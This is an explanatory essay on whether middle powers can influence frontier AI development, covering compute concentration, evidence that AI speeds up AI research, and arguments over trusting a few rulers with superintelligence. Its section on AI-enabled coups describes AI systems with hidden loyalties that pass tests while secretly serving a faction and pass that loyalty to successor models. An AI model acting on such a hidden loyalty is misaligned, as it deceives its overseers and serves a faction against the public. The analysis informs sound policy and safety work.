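# Middle Powers and the Concentration of Power over AI

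## What is a middle power, and how concentrated is AI development?

In the politics of artificial intelligence, a middle power is a country with substantial economic, industrial or diplomatic weight that does not lead in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly released models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China is the only other country whose developers come close. Few would dispute that Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and Germany are middle powers, but several other important countries are harder to classify.

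The term "middle power" is older than AI. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) uses it for states that are neither superpowers nor small powers, and links its new meaning as a political doctrine to a speech that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave at Davos on 20 January 2026. Carney said that the fiction of a rules-based order under American hegemony had collapsed, and called on middle powers to unite.

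### Who belongs on the list

Nobody has the authority to decide which countries are middle powers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that analysts share no definition, thresholds or list, and that a country can more or less nominate itself.

Some analysts define middle powers by what they have, and propose GDP and population as measures. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to AI, using the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have significant research talent, data and computing infrastructure but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone.

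The rival approach defines middle powers by what they try to do. An older school described them as "good international citizens". Higgott (2026) considers that description overstated from the beginning and now outdated, since today's middle powers hedge between the major powers issue by issue. For AI, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the US and China but still aim to influence how AI is developed, deployed and governed. Some lists mix the two approaches. The Global Summitry Project's *Middle Powers and Middle Power Diplomacy*, for example, combines relative size, economic and military weight, and ambition.

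The choice between these approaches matters for borderline cases. A rich country with good universities that is content to buy American AI counts as a middle power under the first approach but not under the second. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as "middle AI powers". Three of those five entries are open to dispute, and so is the omission of Taiwan.

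The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. But few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, so it has little of the diplomatic standing that "middle power" usually implies. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, is too large to be "middle" by population, while Chatham House puts the budget of its national AI strategy at $1.25 billion, which is very small next to what frontier developers spend. The Gulf states have small populations but plenty of capital and energy. The EU is not a country, but it can legislate for a continental market. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) criticises EU members for still competing over where computing centres will go, whose national champion will lead and who will pay. Whether the EU is one very large middle power or 27 countries of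 mixed size depends on the issue and on whether its members agree.

All four meet the broad definition given at the start, but they don't necessarily have the same means or goals.

### What a frontier model takes

A developer first gathers many thousands of specialised chips in data centres and connects them to a power supply. Researchers then design a model and train it on a huge body of text and other data. During training, the chips process this data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the data well. Researchers then train the model further, using examples and corrections from human experts, among other methods. Running the finished model for customers takes more chips. The processing power used at all these stages is called compute.

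American companies design most of the chips. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google and Amazon for much of the remainder, and China's Huawei for a small but growing share. Manufacturing depends on TSMC and is therefore a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they could halt the rest. Some other chokepoints in the chip industry also lie in middle powers. The US government relies on export controls, legal rules that let a government forbid or license the sale or sharing of a technology abroad. These controls limit both what China can buy and what Huawei can make. In *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates, the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

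Electricity is more widely spread, and how fast a data centre can be built matters more than the price of its power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a year's delay cost about $550 million of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling electricity prices cost $441 million. They estimated that getting from project approval to running chips takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirati figure leaves out delays from the war in Iran, and in a prolonged-war scenario the country falls from first place to sixth. The rankings change easily. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster, and governments can influence how long building takes.

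Chatham House goes further and suggests that energy may give middle powers their greatest potential leverage. But *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a survey of 47 countries and territories, stresses that a government does not gain control just because its country's firms hold positions in the AI supply chain or because supply chain activities take place on its soil. The two can also differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but Switzerland hosts one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. The UAE may have the fastest building sites in the world, but its flagship project, Stargate UAE, depends on the US government, Nvidia and OpenAI.

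Middle powers look strongest in research talent, at least on paper. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the US and China. This measure is generous, because it counts a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, and citations reflect past work. Segal describes a different pattern, in which China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers and the United States attracts the most talented. Britain's best-known AI company, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. The flow of talent to the United States may be changing. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, though the country still has more of them than any other.

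Data is the least exclusive input, because most of what developers use for training is public. The expensive part is the material that experts write or label, which companies usually keep private. Careful data selection can make up for some lack of scale. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think, an openly published model that achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, after its developers pruned and curated the training data.

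Developers can buy the remaining inputs if they have enough money. Abecassis and colleagues start from a cost of $480 million for the leading training run of 2025 and project $6.6 billion by 2028. They project that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. They warn that the method is unreliable. Their figures also cover only one run and one cluster, while a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for many experiments and failed attempts.

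Brookings expects five American firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. Private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but this 23-to-1 ratio overstates the American lead because the Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding. For AI infrastructure alone, Abecassis and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts of over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China, a ratio of about three to one. Including public money does little to narrow Europe's gap, since Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, of which Britain supplied $1.6 billion.

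### How the shares divide

An October 2025 estimate in Abecassis and colleagues puts AI compute at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. These figures cover only the clusters in one Epoch AI dataset and add up to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at the end of 2025 at 17.1 million. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimate therefore roughly indicates proportions but is a poor guide to quantities. It also leaves out South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Gulf.

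Epoch AI published a broader count on 27 October 2026, using customs records. Of all the AI compute acquired since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, compared with under 6% for the non-American G7 in the baseline. The difference reflects wider coverage, so it doesn't show that other countries are catching up. Using the same count, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%. China holds about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Smuggling also makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of all Chinese compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

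AI computing power is also unevenly distributed among the middle powers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI chip cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

Compute can also be counted by who owns it or who uses it, and location is probably not the best of these measures for judging who makes decisions about AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use was less concentrated. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to weaker models, social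 media recommendation systems and many other uses.

AI compute may still become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips from larger companies, together used perhaps 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately naive calculation by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third annually, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

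AI development looks somewhat less concentrated when measured by the number of models. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. However, "notable" is a looser category than "frontier", and Brookings does not consider the Korean models equal to the best American and Chinese ones. When the writer Dror Poleg weighted the models in Epoch AI's database by training compute, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the total.

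Open-weight models reduce the effect of this concentration on everyone else, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about three months for certain capabilities and more than six months in general. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model, open or closed, was 2.7% behind the best American one, compared with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

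How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the frontier premium, which is the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If the premium is small, a country behind the frontier loses little. If it is large, for example in cyber defence or scientific research, the same lag could put the country at a serious disadvantage. Test scores are not enough to determine how large the premium is.

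China also shows that a country can build near-frontier models with a modest share of the world's compute. By Epoch AI's count, all countries other than the United States and China together have more compute than China. But that compute is spread across many countries, no one directs it as a whole, and American firms own an unknown share of it.

### Three things a country may want

Governments that say they want "influence over AI" may mean any of three aims, and success at one can leave the others untouched.

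The most ambitious aim is to change which AI systems companies build, how fast they build them, and what precautions they take. A government that achieves this affects people everywhere, including in the United States and China.

A second aim is to shape what AI does at home, in hospitals, schools, factories and the labour market. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues for concentrating on this aim, on the grounds that countries like the UK and Canada will not win a race to build ever larger models, but a model close to the best is good enough for most purposes, and the gains go to whoever puts it to use. A country could fully achieve this aim and still have no say in what the next model is like.

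The third aim is to avoid coercion. A country whose economy runs on foreign models is vulnerable to whoever can switch them off. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. Abecassis and colleagues argue that states either adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent, or hold back and become weak as they fall behind. Brookings sets the more modest goal of keeping dependence from turning into subordination.

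The aims can conflict. An access deal, in which a country gets assured use of frontier models in return for something such as electricity or sites for data centres, helps with the second aim but may increase the exposure that the third is meant to reduce. A stored copy of an open-weight model protects against a cut-off but does not affect how its maker trains the next one. The popular term "sovereign AI" tends to obscure these differences. Chatham House defines it as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests, which covers all three aims. A narrower definition, AI capacity that a state can use and direct without another state's permission, is easier to test.

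Middle powers hold little of the compute, money and leading models, so the first of the two large questions about them is whether they can achieve the most ambitious aim, which is to influence how AI is developed.

The second question is whether it would be better if they did. Segal reports that some people in the leading companies expect superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every strategically important field, within three to five years; other researchers are more sceptical. Whoever had it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. The danger would then be power concentration, in which a small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can stop it. The traditional remedy is checks and balances, which let separate holders of power block, inspect or replace one another. Capable middle powers might supply some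 of these checks, but they might also add competitors to a race that is already hard to slow down.

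## How could AI put most decisions in a few hands?

Rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, workers to keep producing and taxpayers to fund it all, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power gave up within three days, when the forces they had brought into Moscow did not storm the Russian parliament. Needing people's cooperation also gives governments a selfish reason to look after them. Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, that healthy and happy citizens work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel.

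Large undertakings have needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable. If AI could do the same jobs, a leader would need chips and electricity instead of staff, and could give orders to systems that do not strike or desert.

Earlier machines also shifted power. Hadshar notes that the printing press strengthened city merchants against the church. But each machine replaced only particular kinds of work, and people could still refuse to do the rest. AI might replace most kinds at once, though this is a forecast. Armies, tax offices and factories still run mostly on people, and estimates of when that will change vary widely. In one survey Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all human tasks by 2047, and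 the same chance of being able to do all human occupations by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests neither date is very reliable.

### Three pathways to concentrated power

Hadshar describes three ways in which a small group could turn AI labour into political power: seizing institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, and interfering with what everyone else can know. The experts she consulted disagree about which matters most. She worries mainly about combinations of the three, because wealth buys influence over information, and a confused public is easier to deprive of its vote.

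A power grab means using AI to take over an existing institution, such as a government. Coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, partly because so many people would have to join in. But Hadshar points to coups in which a few battalions took power by persuading other forces to stay out, so an automated force would not have to defeat a whole army. She also considers a stranger possibility, in which a group with far better AI than everyone else takes power through superhuman strategy and persuasion, or by secretly building a military force. Even a successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country, and no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

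Through the economic pathway, power could become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, the government would lose its financial reason to keep voters productive and content. Elections might continue but matter less, especially if technology changed a great deal between them. Some oil states already fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens. But Norway is both oil-rich and democratic, which suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

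Interference with knowledge is the least studied of the three. Hadshar lists secrecy, a pace of change too fast to follow, AI advisers that subtly favour their makers, and personalised persuasion campaigns aimed at individual legislators. It is not yet clear how well such persuasion would work. Secrecy is easier to observe. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That is an ordinary commercial reason, and METR could still publish its conclusions, but the Canadian or South Korean government has to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

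Companies sometimes volunteer sensitive information. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which included measurements of the company's progress. He conceded that they would give competitors a clearer view of that progress. Anthropic released comparable data within two weeks.

### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the first pathway in more detail and identifies three risk factors.

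One way is through AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Human officers can refuse illegal orders, so a leader planning a coup has to worry about how many will. If the army replaces those officers with AI systems trained to put the leader's instructions above the law, the leader no longer has that worry. This could happen gradually through normal procurement, and each purchase could look like a sensible way to make the chain of command more reliable. The obvious remedy is to train military and government systems to obey the law, and to have someone other than the leader check that they do.

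AI could also put decisions in a few hands through hidden loyalties. A system could pass its tests and do its job while secretly serving a company executive, a faction of the government or a foreign state. If AI systems help build their successors, a disloyal system could pass on its loyalty, which could then reach an army or a ministry several generations later. Auditors would have the most trouble detecting this if one company's AI were much more sophisticated than the tools available to anyone else. Countries that import their AI have particular reason to care, because honest politicians at home are no protection against a loyalty that someone abroad has built in. Hadshar says this may become possible as AI improves, but presents no case of it.

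The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the best systems. If only a few people could use AI far ahead of everyone else's for weapons development, strategic planning or cyber attacks, they might not need many allies. A mild form of this already exists. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's data include an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google was offering its new top model only to selected users. Developers have ordinary reasons for such delays, including safety testing, and so far the head start appears to be a matter of months. We can only guess whether future AI could ever make a lead of a few months enough for a coup.

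Plotters might also hold back. Relying on an AI system to seize power would be a large risk for anyone who doubts that it shares their goals, because it might turn on them. Most people who hold power today, including elected politicians and rich business owners, would lose from somebody else's coup and would try to stop it. Hadshar worries that AI might advance too quickly for them to notice in time.

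### From one group to one country

The leaders of a coup in Washington or Beijing could decide matters for Japan or Brazil only if their country also became far more powerful than the others. Faster economic growth is one way this could happen.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a country starts with 25% of world output and uses AI to grow 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows 3%. Each year the ratio of its output to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The ratio starts at one to three, passes one to one during the fifth year, and keeps rising as long as the country grows faster. The table gives the country's share of world output when the others match its growth rate, after which the share stays fixed.

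| Time until the others catch up in growth | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 27% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 10 years | 77% |
| 25 years | 99% |

The result depends heavily on how long the lead lasts, and also on the growth rate. At 10% a year instead of 30%, the country would have only 39% after ten years. No large economy has ever sustained 30% growth, so the example rests on a forecast about what AI can do for production. It also assumes that the leader keeps the benefits to itself, but other countries could buy the AI services, invest in the companies that sell them or copy the technology. Hadshar, who calls this process "outgrowing the world", thinks holding on to a monopoly would probably take a deliberate and well-coordinated effort.

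Output is also an imperfect measure of power. In the late 1940s the United States had a larger share of world output than it has today, and until 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage well before it dominated the world economy, if its AI produced weapons or cyber capabilities that nobody else could defend against. This forecast is harder to test than the one about growth.

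### Does a lead feed on itself?

A short lead would probably not be enough for any of this. The main reason to expect a longer one is that AI can help develop AI. Better systems make researchers more productive, the researchers build still better systems, and the developer in front may then move faster than those behind. If this loop were strong enough to keep progress accelerating, it would lead to what many researchers call an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a basic split in opinion. Some observers think the growing use of AI in research is leading to full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

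The best evidence for acceleration comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Progress on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

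If the doubling is real, AI must be making researchers well over twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Growth in compute did not speed up, so better methods had to supply the whole acceleration, which means they were arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted material.

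Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster, doubling output takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to roughly ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic employees informally report a figure of about 12. These figures are close, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and the equal weights are only an assumption. If labour's weight were one third instead of one half, tripling output would take 27 times as much labour.

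An acceleration of this size may still not compound. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, divides the loop into three links. More capable AI has to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to increase the total research effort even if compute is limited, and the extra effort has to produce more capable AI. Since METR's report, he considers the first link much stronger and the third a bit stronger, and he has changed his mind least about the second. The doubling is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that the question "could still go either way".

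Some readers doubt that AI caused the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments by the blogger nostalgebraist begun that year, compares the companies' records on a public index of model capabilities. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models through large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through problems at length. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company had one such jump, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same technique a year later. METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI is evidence against this explanation, but outsiders cannot check the redacted reasons for it. OpenAI's jump put it ahead and Anthropic later overtook it, which is also some evidence against the idea that a lead in AI helps a company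 extend that lead. This evidence is weak, though, because AI agents in 2024 were not yet good enough to contribute much to research.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is METR's analysis of a separate set of data, which OpenAI published in November. It covers 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

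That ratio depends largely on how slow the earlier years were. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden improvement could be the result of two years of ordinary human research and unused compute taking effect together. The commenter calls this the hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is true. It is plausible, and the loss data alone cannot refute it, because they show how fast the models improved but not why.

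A sevenfold change in loss does not mean a sevenfold change in what models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Broader capability indices do not show the same sharp break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item on a METR note of 5 December. METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The loss figures are good evidence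 that pretraining at OpenAI has sped up, but weak evidence that AI is the reason.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. These findings can both be true, because a project that writes code ten times faster may still have to wait for its experiments. But *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports an interview a few weeks later in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in improving AI a major factor in the Gemini 4 models' quality and in their quick succession, four of them in five weeks. He did not claim that the process runs by itself. An interview about new products is weaker evidence than a formal safety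 assessment, though the assessment is also the company's own and may already be out of date.

Google's finding isn't very reassuring, because a gap could open between Anthropic and Google if AI speeds up research at Anthropic but not at Google.

So far, no developer has a runaway lead in released models. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on its general index of model intelligence, and gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 52. Google had been well behind. Its previous model of comparable rank, more than seven months older, scored 30. A developer with enough money, chips and talent can evidently still catch up, at least from that distance. Open-weight models also limit concentration, because they trail the best closed models by only some months and nobody can take back a copy once it has been released.

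Neither comparison includes the models that companies keep for their own use, which matter most for a feedback loop. A six-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, it covers what used to be a year of improvement. On the evidence of 2026, AI is probably speeding up AI research in at least one company, while its rivals remain close. Forecasts that a lead will keep growing, and that a country will turn it into economic or military dominance, have not yet come true.

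## Why not trust a few well-intentioned people to decide?

If AI does leave most decisions to a few people, they might decide well. Leaders of AI companies and governments generally say they want AI to benefit everyone, and some of them surely mean it. A small group of careful, decent people might make better decisions than dozens of quarrelling governments, and anyone who wants middle powers to have a say in how AI develops needs to answer that argument.

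### The case for a few careful people

A group with no rivals would not have to race. It could spend a year testing a dangerous system without worrying that a competitor would release one first, and in an emergency it could act within hours. Advanced AI might also produce so much that the group could make everyone rich at little cost to itself. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) describes three catastrophic risks: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AI. Someone who fears chaos and loss of control much more than concentration of power might accept a good deal of concentration to avoid the other two.

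Seth Herd takes this view further than most in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). He compares a world where an artificial superintelligence (ASI) obeys one person or a small group with one where many people have obedient AI systems that can invent weapons and build still better AI. In the second world, defenders would need an answer to every new weapon, and whoever struck first might win. Preventing this would take surveillance so thorough that the people running it would hold supreme power anyway.

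Herd also disputes the saying that power corrupts. He thinks the struggle for power is what corrupts people, and that most would become better if nobody could take their power away. Kings who lost their thrones risked torture and death, often along with their families. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because their own wealth depended on it, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble faced ruin. Other disasters came from bad information. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would not need anyone's labour and would get honest advice. Most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others, so Herd expects such a ruler to be kind, and to grow wiser over decades or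 centuries.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. He would prefer a small group to a single ruler, and would like some democratic process to direct that group, but he thinks slowing down or pausing would be better still. He stresses that his estimates are uncertain. His account of serfdom comes entirely from asking two AI models. Even his own figures imply an enormous risk for a decision that nobody could reverse, so his case depends on many competing actors being a worse alternative.

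### Living at someone's mercy

Even if Herd is right and the ruler treats everyone well, the philosopher Philip Pettit would object. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) equates freedom with non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI. It uses an earlier definition of Pettit's, by which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. They dominate the other even if they never use this power. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master can withdraw that permission at any time.

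Pettit contrasts this with two older ideas of freedom. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin saw that a prisoner could then become free just by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin thought freedom requires every door to be open, including the doors a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that no doorkeeper can have the power to shut them. His practical test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

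The argument also applies to countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony whose imperial ruler mostly leaves it alone. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. If freedom just means not being interfered with, the people have become less free, which many readers find hard to believe. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 when he argued that a parliament that could compel the American colonies to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last. A middle power whose ministries and hospitals run on a considerate foreign company's AI is in a milder version of the position these colonies were in under imperial rule.

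Some critics think non-domination is just another name for security. They ask what a slave has lost if his master will almost certainly never interfere. Republican philosophers such as Pettit answer that improving the master's character or reducing his power can make people secure, but only reducing his power makes them free. Another objection is that some valuable relationships involve dependence, as when children depend on their parents. But children's rights have reduced parents' arbitrary power without destroying families. The example does show that non-domination is one good among several. If central control were the only way to avoid human extinction, few people would refuse it for the sake of non-domination.

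Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, has a more damaging reply. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower the slave. Even if all three are benevolent, the slave still depends on no two of them changing their minds. Simpson argues that everyone in a society is in this position, because citizens strong enough to restrain a government are also strong enough to gang up on any individual. If a power that others will probably never use is enough to make people unfree, then nobody is free. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

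This seems right, and it means that dividing power cannot remove the need for trust. But divided power is still safer than a single ruler, because many people would have to change their minds and then act together to cause a disaster that a single ruler could cause by changing their mind alone. Pettit can't easily use this defence, since he holds that domination does not depend on how likely interference is, but anyone willing to treat domination as a matter of risk can use it.

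### Power as insulation

Cotton-Barratt (2024) shares Pettit's concern about living at another's mercy, and adds that people with that much power may not stay kind. His essay, *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, is named after the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts whoever wields it. He calls the essay deliberately one-sided, but the corrupting effect he describes is plausible.

Most people want to do good and also want other things. Society rewards decent behaviour and punishes the opposite. Becoming decent is often easier than faking it, because pretence takes effort and others can partly see people's motives. Great power weakens these pressures. A supreme ruler no longer depends on others for rewards and has little punishment to fear. The people nearby hide bad news and criticism, which distorts the ruler's picture of the world. Someone who did slightly unethical things to gain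 power may also have got used to making excuses for them. Cotton-Barratt believes the same mechanism works on companies and other institutions.

Herd and Cotton-Barratt agree that circumstances shape character, but they disagree about whether people behave best when they are safe or when they have to answer to others. Cotton-Barratt concedes to Herd's side that a ruler with absolute power would at least no longer need to do unethical things to get it.

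The very rich, who are about as secure as anyone alive, offer some evidence on whether security makes people generous. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting any poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Herd could reply that billionaires are not secure enough, since they still have rivals and worry about losing their fortunes. But if safety and wealth reliably made people generous, one would expect billionaires to give more.

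Commenters on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), a debate between Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, raise further doubts. One argues that comfort makes people complacent, because moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions that people did not choose. The commenter compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces only the difficulties he requests. Another points out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might want to control public opinion. Herd accepts this concern but replies that the easiest way to be popular would be to make people's lives better. He adds that a ruler who wanted flattery from a superintelligence would probably have to ask for it, but past rulers have seldom been reluctant to do so.

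### Who gets the job, and who comes next

Even if power did not change anyone, the wrong people might get it. Cotton-Barratt expects an organisation that is about to gain great power to attract people who want to control it, and those willing to break rules have an advantage. Herd believes that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most others, but he accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in powerful positions. If 1% of people would make disastrous rulers, and they are ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, the chance that the ruler is one of them is about 9%, close to the upper end of Herd's range.

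Herd's best reply is that people often gain power because others find them trustworthy and cooperative. That is true of many politicians and company founders, and a factor of ten may be too high. But people can fake trustworthiness, and a contest for control of the world's most powerful technology would reward anyone who could.

Good leaders also retire, die or lose their jobs. If each new ruler has a 5% chance of being disastrous, the chance of at least one disaster in ten successions is about 40%. Herd's ruler avoids this problem by holding power for as long as he likes, perhaps for centuries, but then nobody could outlive him if he turned out to be bad.

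Rules could limit the damage. Cotton-Barratt suggests that no individual in a powerful organisation should have too much control over who else holds power in it, since that person could end up controlling everything. However, 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in office might remove such limits once they become inconvenient. Elections also attract ambitious people, but voters can get rid of them, at least in their own country. Canadians and Koreans cannot vote out an American president or the head of an American AI company.

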